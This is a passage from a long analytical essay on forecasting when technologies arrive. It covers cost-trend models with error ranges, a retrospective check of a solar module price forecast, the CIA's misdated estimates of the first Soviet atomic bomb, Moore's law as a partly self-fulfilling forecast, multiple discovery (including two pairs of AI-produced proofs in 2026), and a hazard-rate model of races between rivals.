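For a product that costs 100 today, with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 20 past yearly changes, the median forecast after ten years is 100 × e^(−1), or 37. The error variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or 0.3375, and its square root is 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that in each direction on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 3.12, so it runs from 12 to 115. The product will probably cost about a third as much as today, but there is roughly a 4% chance that it will cost more. This calculation treats the volatility as known, but it too is estimated from the 20 changes, and allowing for that widens the range to between 11 and 124.

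Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 hindcasts, each using only six years of prices to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks persist, so one bad year tends to follow another. They therefore added 0.63 times the previous year's shock to each year's change in the model. The table shows how much this changes the example.

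| Years ahead | Median cost | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67–122 | 67–122 |
| 5 | 61 | 29–126 | 23–159 |
| 10 | 37 | 12–115 | 8–169 |
| 20 | 14 | 2–87 | 1–168 |

With persistent shocks, the chance that the product will cost more in ten years than today rises from 4% to 10%.

The figure of 0.63 needs some caution because Farmer and Lafond chose it to make the predicted errors match the actual ones. When they averaged estimates for the individual technologies, they got only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. The hindcasts are thus good evidence for how errors grow with time, but less independent evidence for how wide the range should be. The model also doesn't explain why one technology improves faster than another. Fast improvement usually comes with high volatility, so a steep trend is not necessarily dependable. The cost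 of milk fell by about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83.

### The solar forecast twelve years later

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for solar modules, starting from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used the same drift and volatility as in the example above, but they had 33 past price changes and allowed for persistent shocks. Their formula gives a median price of 25 cents per watt for 2025, with a 95% range from 5 cents to $1.23, all in 2013 dollars.

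The spot price at the end of 2025 was 9 cents, according to ITRPV, or about 6.5 cents in 2013 dollars. That is inside the range but near its lower end; under the model, a price that low or lower had only about a 5% chance. The price had fallen by 19% a year on average, twice as fast as the median forecast. If the model had assumed independent shocks, the range would have stopped at 7.5 cents and the actual price would have been below it. This result modestly supports the wider range, but one technology cannot show whether such ranges are the right width in general.

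The comparison is also rough, because there is no single price of a solar module. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources into one series, whose figures from 2010 onward are benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. PV Tech reported a median of 30 cents per watt in July 2026 for modules assembled in the United States, where tariffs keep out cheaper imports. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to the median forecast for 2026.

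Prices can also fall when costs don't. PV Tech attributes the steep falls in solar module prices in 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and at the end of 2025 factories could still make about twice as many modules as they shipped. Some of the fall may have come from lower profits for manufacturers instead of better technology. Prices rose by about a cent in 2025, after Chinese reforms halted new factories.

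In the same paper, Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated solar energy's growth, this time without an error range. They noted that if it continued at its past rate, solar could provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The panels in place at the end of 2025 could supply only a few per cent. The method they had tested on dozens of cost trends barely held up, while the casual extension of a growth curve was far too high. Growth rates tend to fall as an industry gets large, and a method that works for cost may not work for output.

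### Trends against experts

Jing Meng and colleagues compared trends with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). For six energy technologies, they collected experts' earlier cost forecasts and made their own with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data from before each forecast. They compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual costs for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account published by CMCC, the research centre of one of the team members.

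The experts' main fault was probably overconfidence. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The comparison fits Fye and colleagues' finding that quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, and it has the advantage of having applied both methods to the same technologies.

But both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts for 2019 above the actual costs of five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, as policies, markets and public attitudes moved in favour of clean power. Such a change would affect all six technologies at once, so they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. The team warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases, since the comparison covered few technologies and at most ten years.

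*Clean technology cost projections* reports that many of the projections used in energy planning are still too pessimistic, overestimating the future costs of solar modules and batteries. Applying a correction based on clean energy in the 2010s to other forecasts might make them worse. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias the other way in their broader collection, where progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slower than forecast.

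Experts can still help where there is no trend to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate things they could observe about a new technology, namely how complex its design is and how much each installation has to be customised, instead of guessing what it will cost. They then looked up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method against the history of solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. They already knew how these three had turned out, so the check is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

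### Broken trends and missing failures

Trends break, which is the obvious objection to forecasting from them. The cost of building coal-fired power stations in the United States fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Kahn and Wiener themselves expected at least one historical turning point, and probably several, in any period lasting decades.

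Farmer and Lafond reply that their data already contain such breaks. They did not remove the years in which a trend changed, so a hindcast made just before a break counts as a large error and widens the ranges for every later forecast. The ranges therefore already include the risk that a trend might end. Justifying a wider range for a particular trend requires a reason to think it is more likely to break than most.

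This is a good answer to the kinds of breaks that the data include. But 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised costs throughout the chemical industry. A pooled test most needs to include shocks like this one, which hit dozens of trends at once.

The choice of technologies also introduces selection bias. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but required at least ten years of prices and output without a gap. A product that failed after three years, as the Picturephone did, could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for lack of clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.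 Their results hardly changed when they repeated the analysis with a random half of the technologies. This rules out dependence on a few odd cases, but it cannot correct for failures that never entered the database.

Even in this favourable collection, one technology in five showed no significant fall in cost, so a forecaster should allow some probability that a young technology will have no lasting trend.

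### Curves without a mechanism

Luu faults Kurzweil, among other futurists, for extending curves without asking what drives them. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would add more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people can live.

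Kurzweil also predicted that computing would improve at an accelerating exponential rate. By Luu's account, he fitted a curve to data on silicon chips plus one much older point from before silicon, and the older point made the curve bend upwards. Smaller transistors had made processors faster partly because each one also used less power, an effect called Dennard scaling. Engineers at the time expected this effect to end soon, so they knew that progress would not accelerate. Luu recalls that even undergraduate courses discussed the coming end of Dennard scaling.

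Plain extrapolation would have avoided some of these errors. Anyone who extended the measured gain in life expectancy would have predicted another two or three years per decade, not an end to ageing. Farmer and Lafond's method also uses the average past rate and has no term for acceleration. But extrapolation would not have solved the problem with chips, because the number of transistors kept rising after their speed had levelled off. Someone who extended the transistor trend correctly could still have been wrong about how fast computers would run, and only knowledge of the mechanism would have helped.

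A forecast of the cost of wind power can be far off if it uses the learning rate for the wrong quantity. *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar* estimates that the cost of building American wind farms fell by 7% with each doubling of experience, while the cost of the electricity they produced fell by 15%. Applying the 7% rate to the 1982 electricity cost overestimates the 2020 cost almost fourfold, because it misses other improvements that made the electricity cheaper. Forecasts also depend on whose experience is counted. In a study of electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, *The structure of technological learning* found that projections with the same learning rate can differ materially, depending on whether the forecaster assumes that everyone learns from everyone else or that each region and each type of machine has to gain its own experience.

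A forecaster who understands the mechanism behind a trend can also work out what must happen for it to continue. At a drift of −0.10, a module that costs 9 cents per watt now will cost 3.3 cents per watt in ten years. PV Tech reports that the industry expects the leading type of cell to use 6.3 milligrams of silver per watt by then. At the June 2026 silver price, that would cost 1.5 cents per watt, nearly half the price of the module. To stay on the trend, makers will probably have to use less silver, replace it, or find large savings elsewhere. Some are already turning to copper, so the trend won't necessarily end, but the calculation helps a forecaster choose which experiments to watch.

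### What the price does not show

A cost trend can continue even when one version of a product replaces another. In 2024 a type of solar cell called TOPCon overtook the previous leader, PERC, in market share. The fitted learning rate barely changed, and ITRPV found almost no difference in price between modules of the two types. Someone forecasting only the price did not need to know which type would win, but the price could not help an investor choose between a TOPCon factory and a PERC factory.

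It was equally uninformative about firms, because the curve looks the same whether a low price comes from one dominant manufacturer or from dozens that are all losing money.

The trend also doesn't show how far panel prices must fall for solar power to beat its rivals. Buyers care about the cost of electricity, which depends on sunshine, land, wages, interest rates and other equipment as well as panels. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* cites International Renewable Energy Agency figures showing that a megawatt-hour of solar electricity cost $35 in India in 2025, $65 in Germany and $95 in Central America and the Caribbean. The panel price at which solar power beats its rivals therefore differs from country to country, and a forecaster has to choose one before using the trend to predict a date.

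## Turning a forecast into a date, and why this is often the hardest part

Once a forecaster has a trend and a threshold, a simple division gives a date. Suppose a product costs 100 today, the logarithm of its cost has a drift of −0.10 a year, and buyers will switch to it when it costs 10. The logarithm must fall by ln(100/10), or 2.30, which takes 23 years at 0.10 a year. Estimating how far off the 23 years could be is much harder.

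### When a trend reaches a threshold

Random shocks can bring the cost down to 10 sooner or later than the average trend would. The *first-passage time* is when a randomly varying trend first reaches a threshold. Statisticians use it to model many kinds of waiting time, as Lee and Whitmore describe in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2006). In one model of strikes, for example, the gap between management's and workers' positions varies at random but tends to shrink, and the strike ends when the gap reaches zero.

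Let L be the distance to the threshold on the logarithmic scale, μ the yearly speed of decline and σ the volatility. If the shocks are independent, the waiting time follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025), which applies the model to patients' health, gives its mean as L/μ and its shape parameter as L²/σ². The variance is the cube of the mean divided by the shape parameter, which comes to

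Lσ²/μ³.

Farmer and Lafond's model of solar modules uses a volatility of 0.15. With that value, the variance in the example is 2.30 × 0.0225/0.001, or 51.8, so the standard deviation is about 7 years. The cost has a 10% chance of reaching 10 before year 15, a 50% chance of reaching it by year 22, and a 10% chance of taking more than 33 years.

A faster trend gives a much more exact date, because the variance depends on the cube of the speed.

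| | Falling by 0.10 a year | Falling by 0.50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| Standard deviation, with a volatility of 0.15 | 7.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Change in the date if the threshold is wrong by a factor of two | 6.9 years | 1.4 years |

The 0.6 years is a little too low, since fast trends are usually more volatile. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of transistors fell by about 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, which gives a standard deviation of 1.0 year.

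The last row of the table is ln 2, or 0.69, divided by the speed. Errors of this size are common, because nobody knows exactly what price will make buyers switch. The atomic bomb project had a similar problem with a physical threshold. In June 1942 its scientists thought that a bomb would need 5 to 10 kilograms of explosive material. By December, according to *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, they thought an efficient one needed 25. Each planned plant would make a kilogram a day, fast enough to produce the extra material for the first bomb in less than three weeks. The error therefore need not have delayed the programme much, though it greatly increased the cost.

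The speed of the trend is uncertain too. Solar's drift of −0.10 is estimated from 33 yearly changes, so its standard error is 0.15/√33, or 0.026. The 95% range for the speed is therefore about 0.05 to 0.15, which gives an average wait of 47 years at the slow end and 15 at the fast end. Even if the speed were known, the standard deviation of the wait would rise from 7 years to about 10 if shocks persist as strongly as Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest.

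A forecaster should also decide whether the event is the first dip below the threshold or a lasting fall. In the example, the product has a 50% chance of costing less than 10 after exactly 23 years, but a 56% chance of having reached 10 at some point by then. A company building a factory around the product would care more about the first figure.

The model can also be used to calculate the probability that a cost never reaches the threshold. If the cost drifts away from the threshold at speed μ, the chance that it ever reaches it is exp(−2Lμ/σ²). Lee and Whitmore use this formula for patients who are cured. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by 0.13 a year with a volatility of 0.22. If that had continued indefinitely, the cost would have had only a 2% chance of ever falling by half. With no drift, a cost is certain to reach any threshold, but a fall from 100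 to 10 at a volatility of 0.15 would have an even chance of taking more than 500 years.

### Ideas that waited for cheap components

Virtual reality shows how a technology can depend on a trend in another industry. Gwern writes that people had the idea in the 1950s, more than half a century before the computers and screens were good enough. Jaron Lanier, who helped to develop the field, blames the delay on the cost of components, especially sensors, displays and batteries. Early headsets relied on magnetic, ultrasonic or optical equipment around the room to track where the wearer was looking. Later ones could use a camera on the headset, once the necessary computing had become cheap. These improvements came from decades of progress in chips and from the manufacture of billions of smartphones, which no research project in virtual reality could have paid for.

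Smartphones also took a long time to catch on. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab were describing pocket computers in the 1980s. One observer of the phone industry, whom Gwern quotes, expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed again and again before sales suddenly soared. A steady fall in the cost of components can produce a sudden change like this if hardly anyone buys the product until it is good and cheap enough. Until then, a forecaster can learn very little from sales about how close that point is, and more from the cost and performance of the components.

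Videophones also needed cheap cameras, screens and connections. The Picturephone required its own expensive equipment, whereas later callers could use a phone they had bought for other purposes. Only the extra cost of a video call mattered to them, and that had fallen almost to nothing.

Cost was only part of the reason virtual reality was delayed. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, a headset maker that Facebook bought in 2014, says that someone could have built the Oculus Rift for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. If this founder's own account is right, the necessary parts were affordable several years before anyone used them successfully. The date when the parts become affordable is then only the earliest likely date for the product.

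Luckey also points out that researchers had little reason to publish a paper concluding that virtual reality was useless for now and they should do something else for 20 years. A forecaster may therefore learn more by asking them which component falls short, and by how much, than by asking whether the technology is ready. Entrepreneurs keep trying too early because whoever tries at the right moment may win the whole market, so their failures show only that the technology was not ready at the time.

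All three of these ideas eventually worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often an idea that seems to need only cheap parts will never work.

### Several missing parts

A product that needs a better battery, a better screen and a better sensor has to wait for whichever comes last. Suppose work on all three starts now, the waits are independent, and each part has the same chance of arriving in any year, with an average wait of 10 years. The average wait for the last of them is

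10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3),

or about 18 years. Each part has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years, but the chance that all three do is only 25%. A forecaster who asked a specialist in each part and averaged their answers would expect the product eight years too early.

The size of this delay depends on how unpredictable the parts are. If each took 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the waits were independent and normally distributed, the last would arrive after about 12.5 years on average. If all three depended on the same thing, such as a single budget, they might arrive together after about 10 years. If the work had to happen in sequence, the total would average 30 years. If any one of the three parts were enough, the average wait would be about 7.5 years.

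### Events without a trend

Some prerequisites have no trend to extend. In 1933, for example, Szilard could not have used a graph to predict when someone would discover fission. For such an event, a forecaster can estimate a *hazard rate*, the chance that it happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet.

If the hazard rate is a constant 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years and the standard deviation is also about 20 years. The event has about a 10% chance of happening in the first two years and about a 10% chance of taking more than 45. If it hasn't happened after ten years, the average remaining wait is still 20 years.

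Dates become more predictable, relative to the length of the wait, when a technology needs several such events in succession. If it needs four successive discoveries and each takes 5 years on average, the total again averages 20 years, but the standard deviation is only 10, because a quick discovery can make up for a slow one. Lee and Whitmore include such sequences among their first-passage models.

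Nobody knows the hazard rate of a breakthrough, so a long wait is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the rate is 10% or 1% a year. After 20 years without the event, the chance that the rate is 1% rises from 50% to 87%, and the forecaster's estimate for the next year should fall from 5.5% to about 2.2%. This works only if people were trying throughout, because 20 years without attempts would be almost no evidence about the rate.

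### The Soviet bomb

The American analysts who tried to predict the first Soviet atomic test already had the country and the technology specified, so they only had to forecast the date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) follows their estimates over three years.

| Estimate made | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
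| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. In July 1948, the analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date, five years away, but the test came after only 14 months. Steury writes that the estimates had become "more precise but less accurate". Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, adds that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test. By then, an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from it.

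The analysts' main mistake was to believe that a shortage of high-grade uranium ore would hold up the whole Soviet programme. Soviet engineers were using poorer ore from the Urals, and there was evidence that they had plenty of it. A chemical engineer in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that a factory there was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium east each month. Calcium is used to extract uranium metal from its ore, and the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons of it a year. By later calculations, each monthly shipment could have produced 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts knew about the calcium but put more trust in pre-war geological surveys.

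In July 1948, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The memorandum raised the expected number of bombs but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. If the CIA expected a late date because the Soviets were short of uranium, the higher uranium estimate should have brought the date forward.

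American experience misled them as well. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small reactor like the American one of December 1942 and would now progress at the American rate. They therefore put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at January 1950, 31 months later, which is how long the Americans had taken from their first reactor to their first test. But the Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and Burr reports that espionage saved them a year or two.

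After the test, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the forecast had been off by only a few months, counting from mid-1950. The committee's chairman then read out the estimate of mid-1953. Both men could cite the documents because the analysts had called mid-1950 "remotely possible" without giving a probability.

According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, also shocked the Americans, coming just nine months after their own first test. Both programmes were secret, so these failures may exaggerate how hard it is to date a technology that companies develop in public.

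### Forecasts that change the date

Burr writes that Soviet leaders kept their first test secret partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. After Truman announced the test, it did help motivate a 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. A forecast that a rival is close to success can have the same effect as news of a test. Similarly, Szilard could not say in 1939 how long a bomb would take, partly because that depended on how Roosevelt responded to the letter.

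War, budgets and political decisions can change the pace of any trend. When the forecast itself influences them, the forecaster cannot treat them as outside events. For example, a warning may lead people to prevent what it predicts, or a promising date may attract the money needed to meet it.

Moore's law is the usual example of a partly self-fulfilling forecast. In 1965 Moore expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, which implied 65,000 by 1975. The largest memory chip in general use at about that time had fewer than half as many, according to the Electrochemical Society. Moore then predicted a doubling every two years, which proved extremely accurate.

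Carver Mead, an engineer who promoted the idea in its early years, attributes this accuracy to people's belief in the future and their willingness to work for it. The trade magazine Bits&Chips quotes Moore agreeing that such a forecast becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable, and Mollick (2006) traces how foreign competition helped make the industry accept it as fact. A firm that expected its rivals to double the number of components on a chip in two years had good reason to plan for the same.

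The evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who knew the industry well, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the forecast. Belief alone also could not have been enough, since Moore's faster forecast of 1965 was public for ten years and the industry still fell behind it.

### What "hardest" means

As the battery forecast showed, any part of a forecast looks harder when the forecaster has to be more specific about it, so testing whether timing is the hardest part requires a fair comparison. Uncertainty can be measured in bits. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one.

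Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, and any of five firms is equally likely to build it. The year carries 4.3 bits of uncertainty and the firm 2.3, so timing looks harder to predict. If the forecaster only has to name the decade, timing carries 1 bit and looks easier. With 25 possible firms instead of five, the firm carries 4.6 bits and is harder to predict than the year.

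The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that nobody can know what day of the week dangerous AI will arrive, but nobody could describe its design in that much detail either.

It is fairer to divide each part of a forecast only as finely as a decision requires. An investor whose money will run out in three years needs to know the date to within a year or so, and may also need to pick the right firm. A city laying cables that will last 40 years may need to know only the decade, and may not care who makes the equipment. Timing is probably the harder part for the investor but not for the city.

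Dates are still likely to be harder to forecast than functions, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the speed and still be right about the outcome, as with rivals adopting a technology. In the example of the product that costs 100, the cost is certain to reach 10 eventually under the model, but the date has a standard deviation of 7 years even if the speed is known. Fye and colleagues found low success rates for dated forecasts, especially beyond ten years, which fits this reasoning.

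This suggests that predicting when a technology will arrive is usually harder than predicting what it will do, if the date has to be right to within a few years. It doesn't show that timing is harder to predict than who will build the technology, because nobody has measured how often forecasters get the builder right. It also doesn't show that timing is harder to predict than how the technology will be implemented. Vannevar Bush's prediction of a microfilm desk and the Einstein letter's prediction of a bomb carried by boat were both wrong about that.

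### When the date was the easier part

By August 1944, the leaders of the Manhattan Project could predict accurately when a uranium bomb would be ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the Army's chief of staff to expect one by 1 August 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were so confident in it that they did not test it before the United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

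Groves also promised implosion bombs, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material from all sides, for the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. The method was new, and in April Groves told the Secretary of War in *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945) that scientific difficulties had ended the hope of having an implosion bomb in late spring. The first test took place on 16 July, about two weeks after the quarter ended.

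Other features of the implosion bomb were much harder to predict than its date. The laboratory had first planned to use plutonium in a gun, but gave this up in July 1944 because an impurity would have set the bomb off too early. In the autumn of 1944, scientists expected an implosion bomb to release the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*. The actual figure was 21,000 tons, so a forecaster who relied on the project's estimates that autumn would have missed the date by a few weeks and the energy by a factor of about 20.

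The dates were good because one organisation controlled the work, had almost unlimited money, understood most of the remaining steps and was forecasting only a year ahead. The project's December 1942 schedule had been much vaguer.

The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that the chip industry's productivity grew by 25 to 30% a year for nearly three decades. This steady pace made it easier to predict when the next generation of memory chips would arrive than who would lead the market. Intel, which Gordon Moore co-founded, stopped making its main type of memory chip in 1985 after losing ground to Japanese competitors.

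This industry's shared roadmap set out what chips should be able to do up to 15 years ahead, but its editors repeatedly had to lower the projections beyond about five years. In 2007 they sharply cut their forecasts of processor speed, which three earlier editions had kept high. Engineers had known about the physical problems for years, but they could not predict whether someone would find a way round them in time.

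### Building a date distribution

A forecaster can combine these sources of uncertainty one at a time. In the earlier example of the product that costs 100, the event can be defined as the first day it is both competitive and legally on sale.

The forecaster starts with the trend alone, using a speed of 0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and a threshold of 10. Next, they replace the single threshold with a range, which here means a 50% chance that it is 10 and a 25% chance each that it is 5 or 20. They then list the bottlenecks that the trend does not include. This product also needs a safety approval, which could come at any time and takes 10 years on average, so the forecaster multiplies the chance that the price is low enough by the chance that the approval has come.

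Next, the forecaster allows for the chance that a breakthrough will produce a new design that avoids both obstacles, and gives this a hazard rate of 1% a year. Finally, the forecaster sets aside some probability for "never", in case the trend stops for good or people turn out not to want the product. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, one technology in five showed no significant fall in cost. This product already has a long record of improvement, so the forecaster uses 10%.

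| Chance that the event has happened | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 30 | By year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | Under 1% | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| With a range of thresholds | 3% | 41% | 80% | 96% |
| With the approval | 2% | 35% | 76% | 94% |
| With a possible breakthrough | 12% | 47% | 83% | 96% |
| With 10% for "never" | 10% | 42% | 74% | 86% |

The chance that the event has happened reaches 50% in year 22, the same year as for the trend alone, so a forecaster who reported only the median date would see no benefit from the extra work. But the chance that it happens in the first ten years, which was almost zero under the trend alone, is now one in ten, and so is the chance that it never happens.

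The inputs for the breakthrough and for "never" are judgements that largely determine the two ends of the forecast, so the calculation is worth repeating with other values. It is also worth trying several speeds for the trend, because the table treats the speed as known. A forecaster who has already multiplied by the chance that the technology works should leave out the last row to avoid counting the same risk twice.

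The distribution also shows how to revise the forecast if the event doesn't happen. After 20 years without it, the forecaster removes the 42% probability assigned to those years and scales up the rest to total 100%. The chance of "never" then rises from 10% to 17%, even if no one has learned anything else about the product.

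## Forecasting the actor: replaceable inventors, races and late entrants

A forecaster can often predict when a product will arrive without predicting who will make it, by assuming that somebody will build it once the parts are cheap enough. That assumption is reasonable if many people could do the work, but risky if only one could. Forecasting the actor therefore starts with asking what would happen if the leading candidate dropped out. If someone else would soon finish the job, the candidate is replaceable, and the forecaster can be confident about the technology even with little idea of who will produce it.

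### How often people duplicate a discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention depends mainly on a society's existing knowledge and tools, and much less on any particular inventor.

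The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery, in which two or more parties independently find the same thing, is the normal case. A discovery with only one known author often looks unique because other researchers dropped the problem when they read that a rival had solved it, and left no trace of their work. Merton still thought genius was real. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so it took many other scientists to duplicate his work.

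Critics object that many of the listed cases group different inventions together. Ogburn and Thomas counted the electric telegraph as one invention with several inventors. But the English telegraph of William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone pointed needles at letters, while Samuel Morse's marked pulses on a paper tape. The two machines served the same function in different ways, so the case can help someone forecast whether people will send messages by wire, but not which machine they will use.

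Chance is another possible explanation for multiple discoveries. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded pickers, each reaching for one apple at random. The number of hands on an apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, so the chance of exactly k hands is e^(−1)/k!. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more. Merton had also studied 264 multiples, a coincidence that makes the two easy to compare.

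| Number of discoverers | Apples with that many hands | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this argument in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979). If discoveries were so close to inevitable that people missed only 1% of those ready to be made, the Poisson average would be ln 100, or 4.6, and pairs would make up 11% of all multiples. In Merton's list they make up 68%. Under Price's assumptions, people miss 37% of the discoveries, and only 42% of those they make have more than one discoverer.

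Merton's point about abandoned work weakens this reasoning. If researchers stop when a rival publishes, pairs will dominate the list even where ten people would eventually have succeeded. The surplus of cases with five or more discoverers also suggests that some discoveries were much riper than others. The lists contain only duplicated discoveries, so they don't directly give the share of all discoveries that were made more than once. They do support the conclusion that someone else would often have made the discovery, though not always soon, since ten years or more separated the discoverers in about a third of Merton's cases.

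### Two pairs of proofs in the autumn of 2026

In late October 2026 the AI company OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its rival Anthropic released a refutation soon afterwards. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

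On 23 November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Mathematicians had wanted a proof since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

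The companies probably did not copy each other. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the company's model found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic published first in November, but OpenAI's proof gives a weaker bound on the number of steps, and a copyist would normally have at least matched the original. Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported for China's *Science and Technology Daily* that the November papers share some ideas but differ in several key steps.

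The gap between two publications can be much shorter than the gap between the discoveries. The papers on VP ≠ VNP came out about four hours apart, almost certainly because OpenAI already had most of the proof and published when its rival did. If OpenAI had still faced an average wait of a year, with the same chance of success every day, its chance of finishing within four hours would have been about 1 in 2,200. Anthropic had found its 3-SAT algorithm well before OpenAI's announcement but released the paper only afterwards, though its researchers were also improving the presentation in the meantime.

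The companies also had access to the same published mathematics, chose the same well-known problems, and had both recently built models strong enough to solve them. These similarities make the pairs poor evidence for two independent routes to a result, but they are good evidence that the actor was replaceable, because whatever enabled one company to succeed had also enabled the other. Fortnow mentions two further proofs of the October result, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, but these don't count as multiples because both researchers already knew that the hypothesis was false.

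A smaller case from July shows the common cause more directly. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes two papers on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from making two usable copies of a secret message. Seyoon Ragavan, an MIT student, wrote one, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the other. They submitted the papers three hours apart. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the problem at the same talk that month, and Ragavan and the professors used the same new OpenAI model. Ragavan redirected it about every two hours, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA to propose and criticise solutions.

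Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier, so the solution probably depended on the new model. If either team had dropped out, the result would still have appeared that day. A forecaster might have guessed that someone would solve the problem soon after such a model came out, but could hardly have picked these three people from everyone with access to it.

### A race between five rivals

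A simple model shows what replaceability does to a forecast. Suppose five rivals are working on the same invention, and each has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, so that each would take 20 years on average alone. If they work independently, their hazards add up to 25% a year. The first success then comes after 1/0.25, or 4 years on average, and each rival has a 20% chance of achieving it. In general, a rival's chance of being first is its own hazard divided by the sum of everybody's:

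P(i is first) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

If one rival becomes twice as fast, its hazard is 10% and the total is 30%. Its chance of being first rises to 33%, and each other rival's chance falls to 17%. The faster rival is still twice as likely to lose as to win, and the average wait falls only from 4 years to 3.3.

A shared bottleneck changes the date much more. Suppose all the rivals must wait an average of 19 years for the same missing component, and each then needs an average of one more year to finish. Each would still take 20 years on average alone, but the first success now comes after an average of 19.2 years instead of 4, because competition shortens only the last stage.

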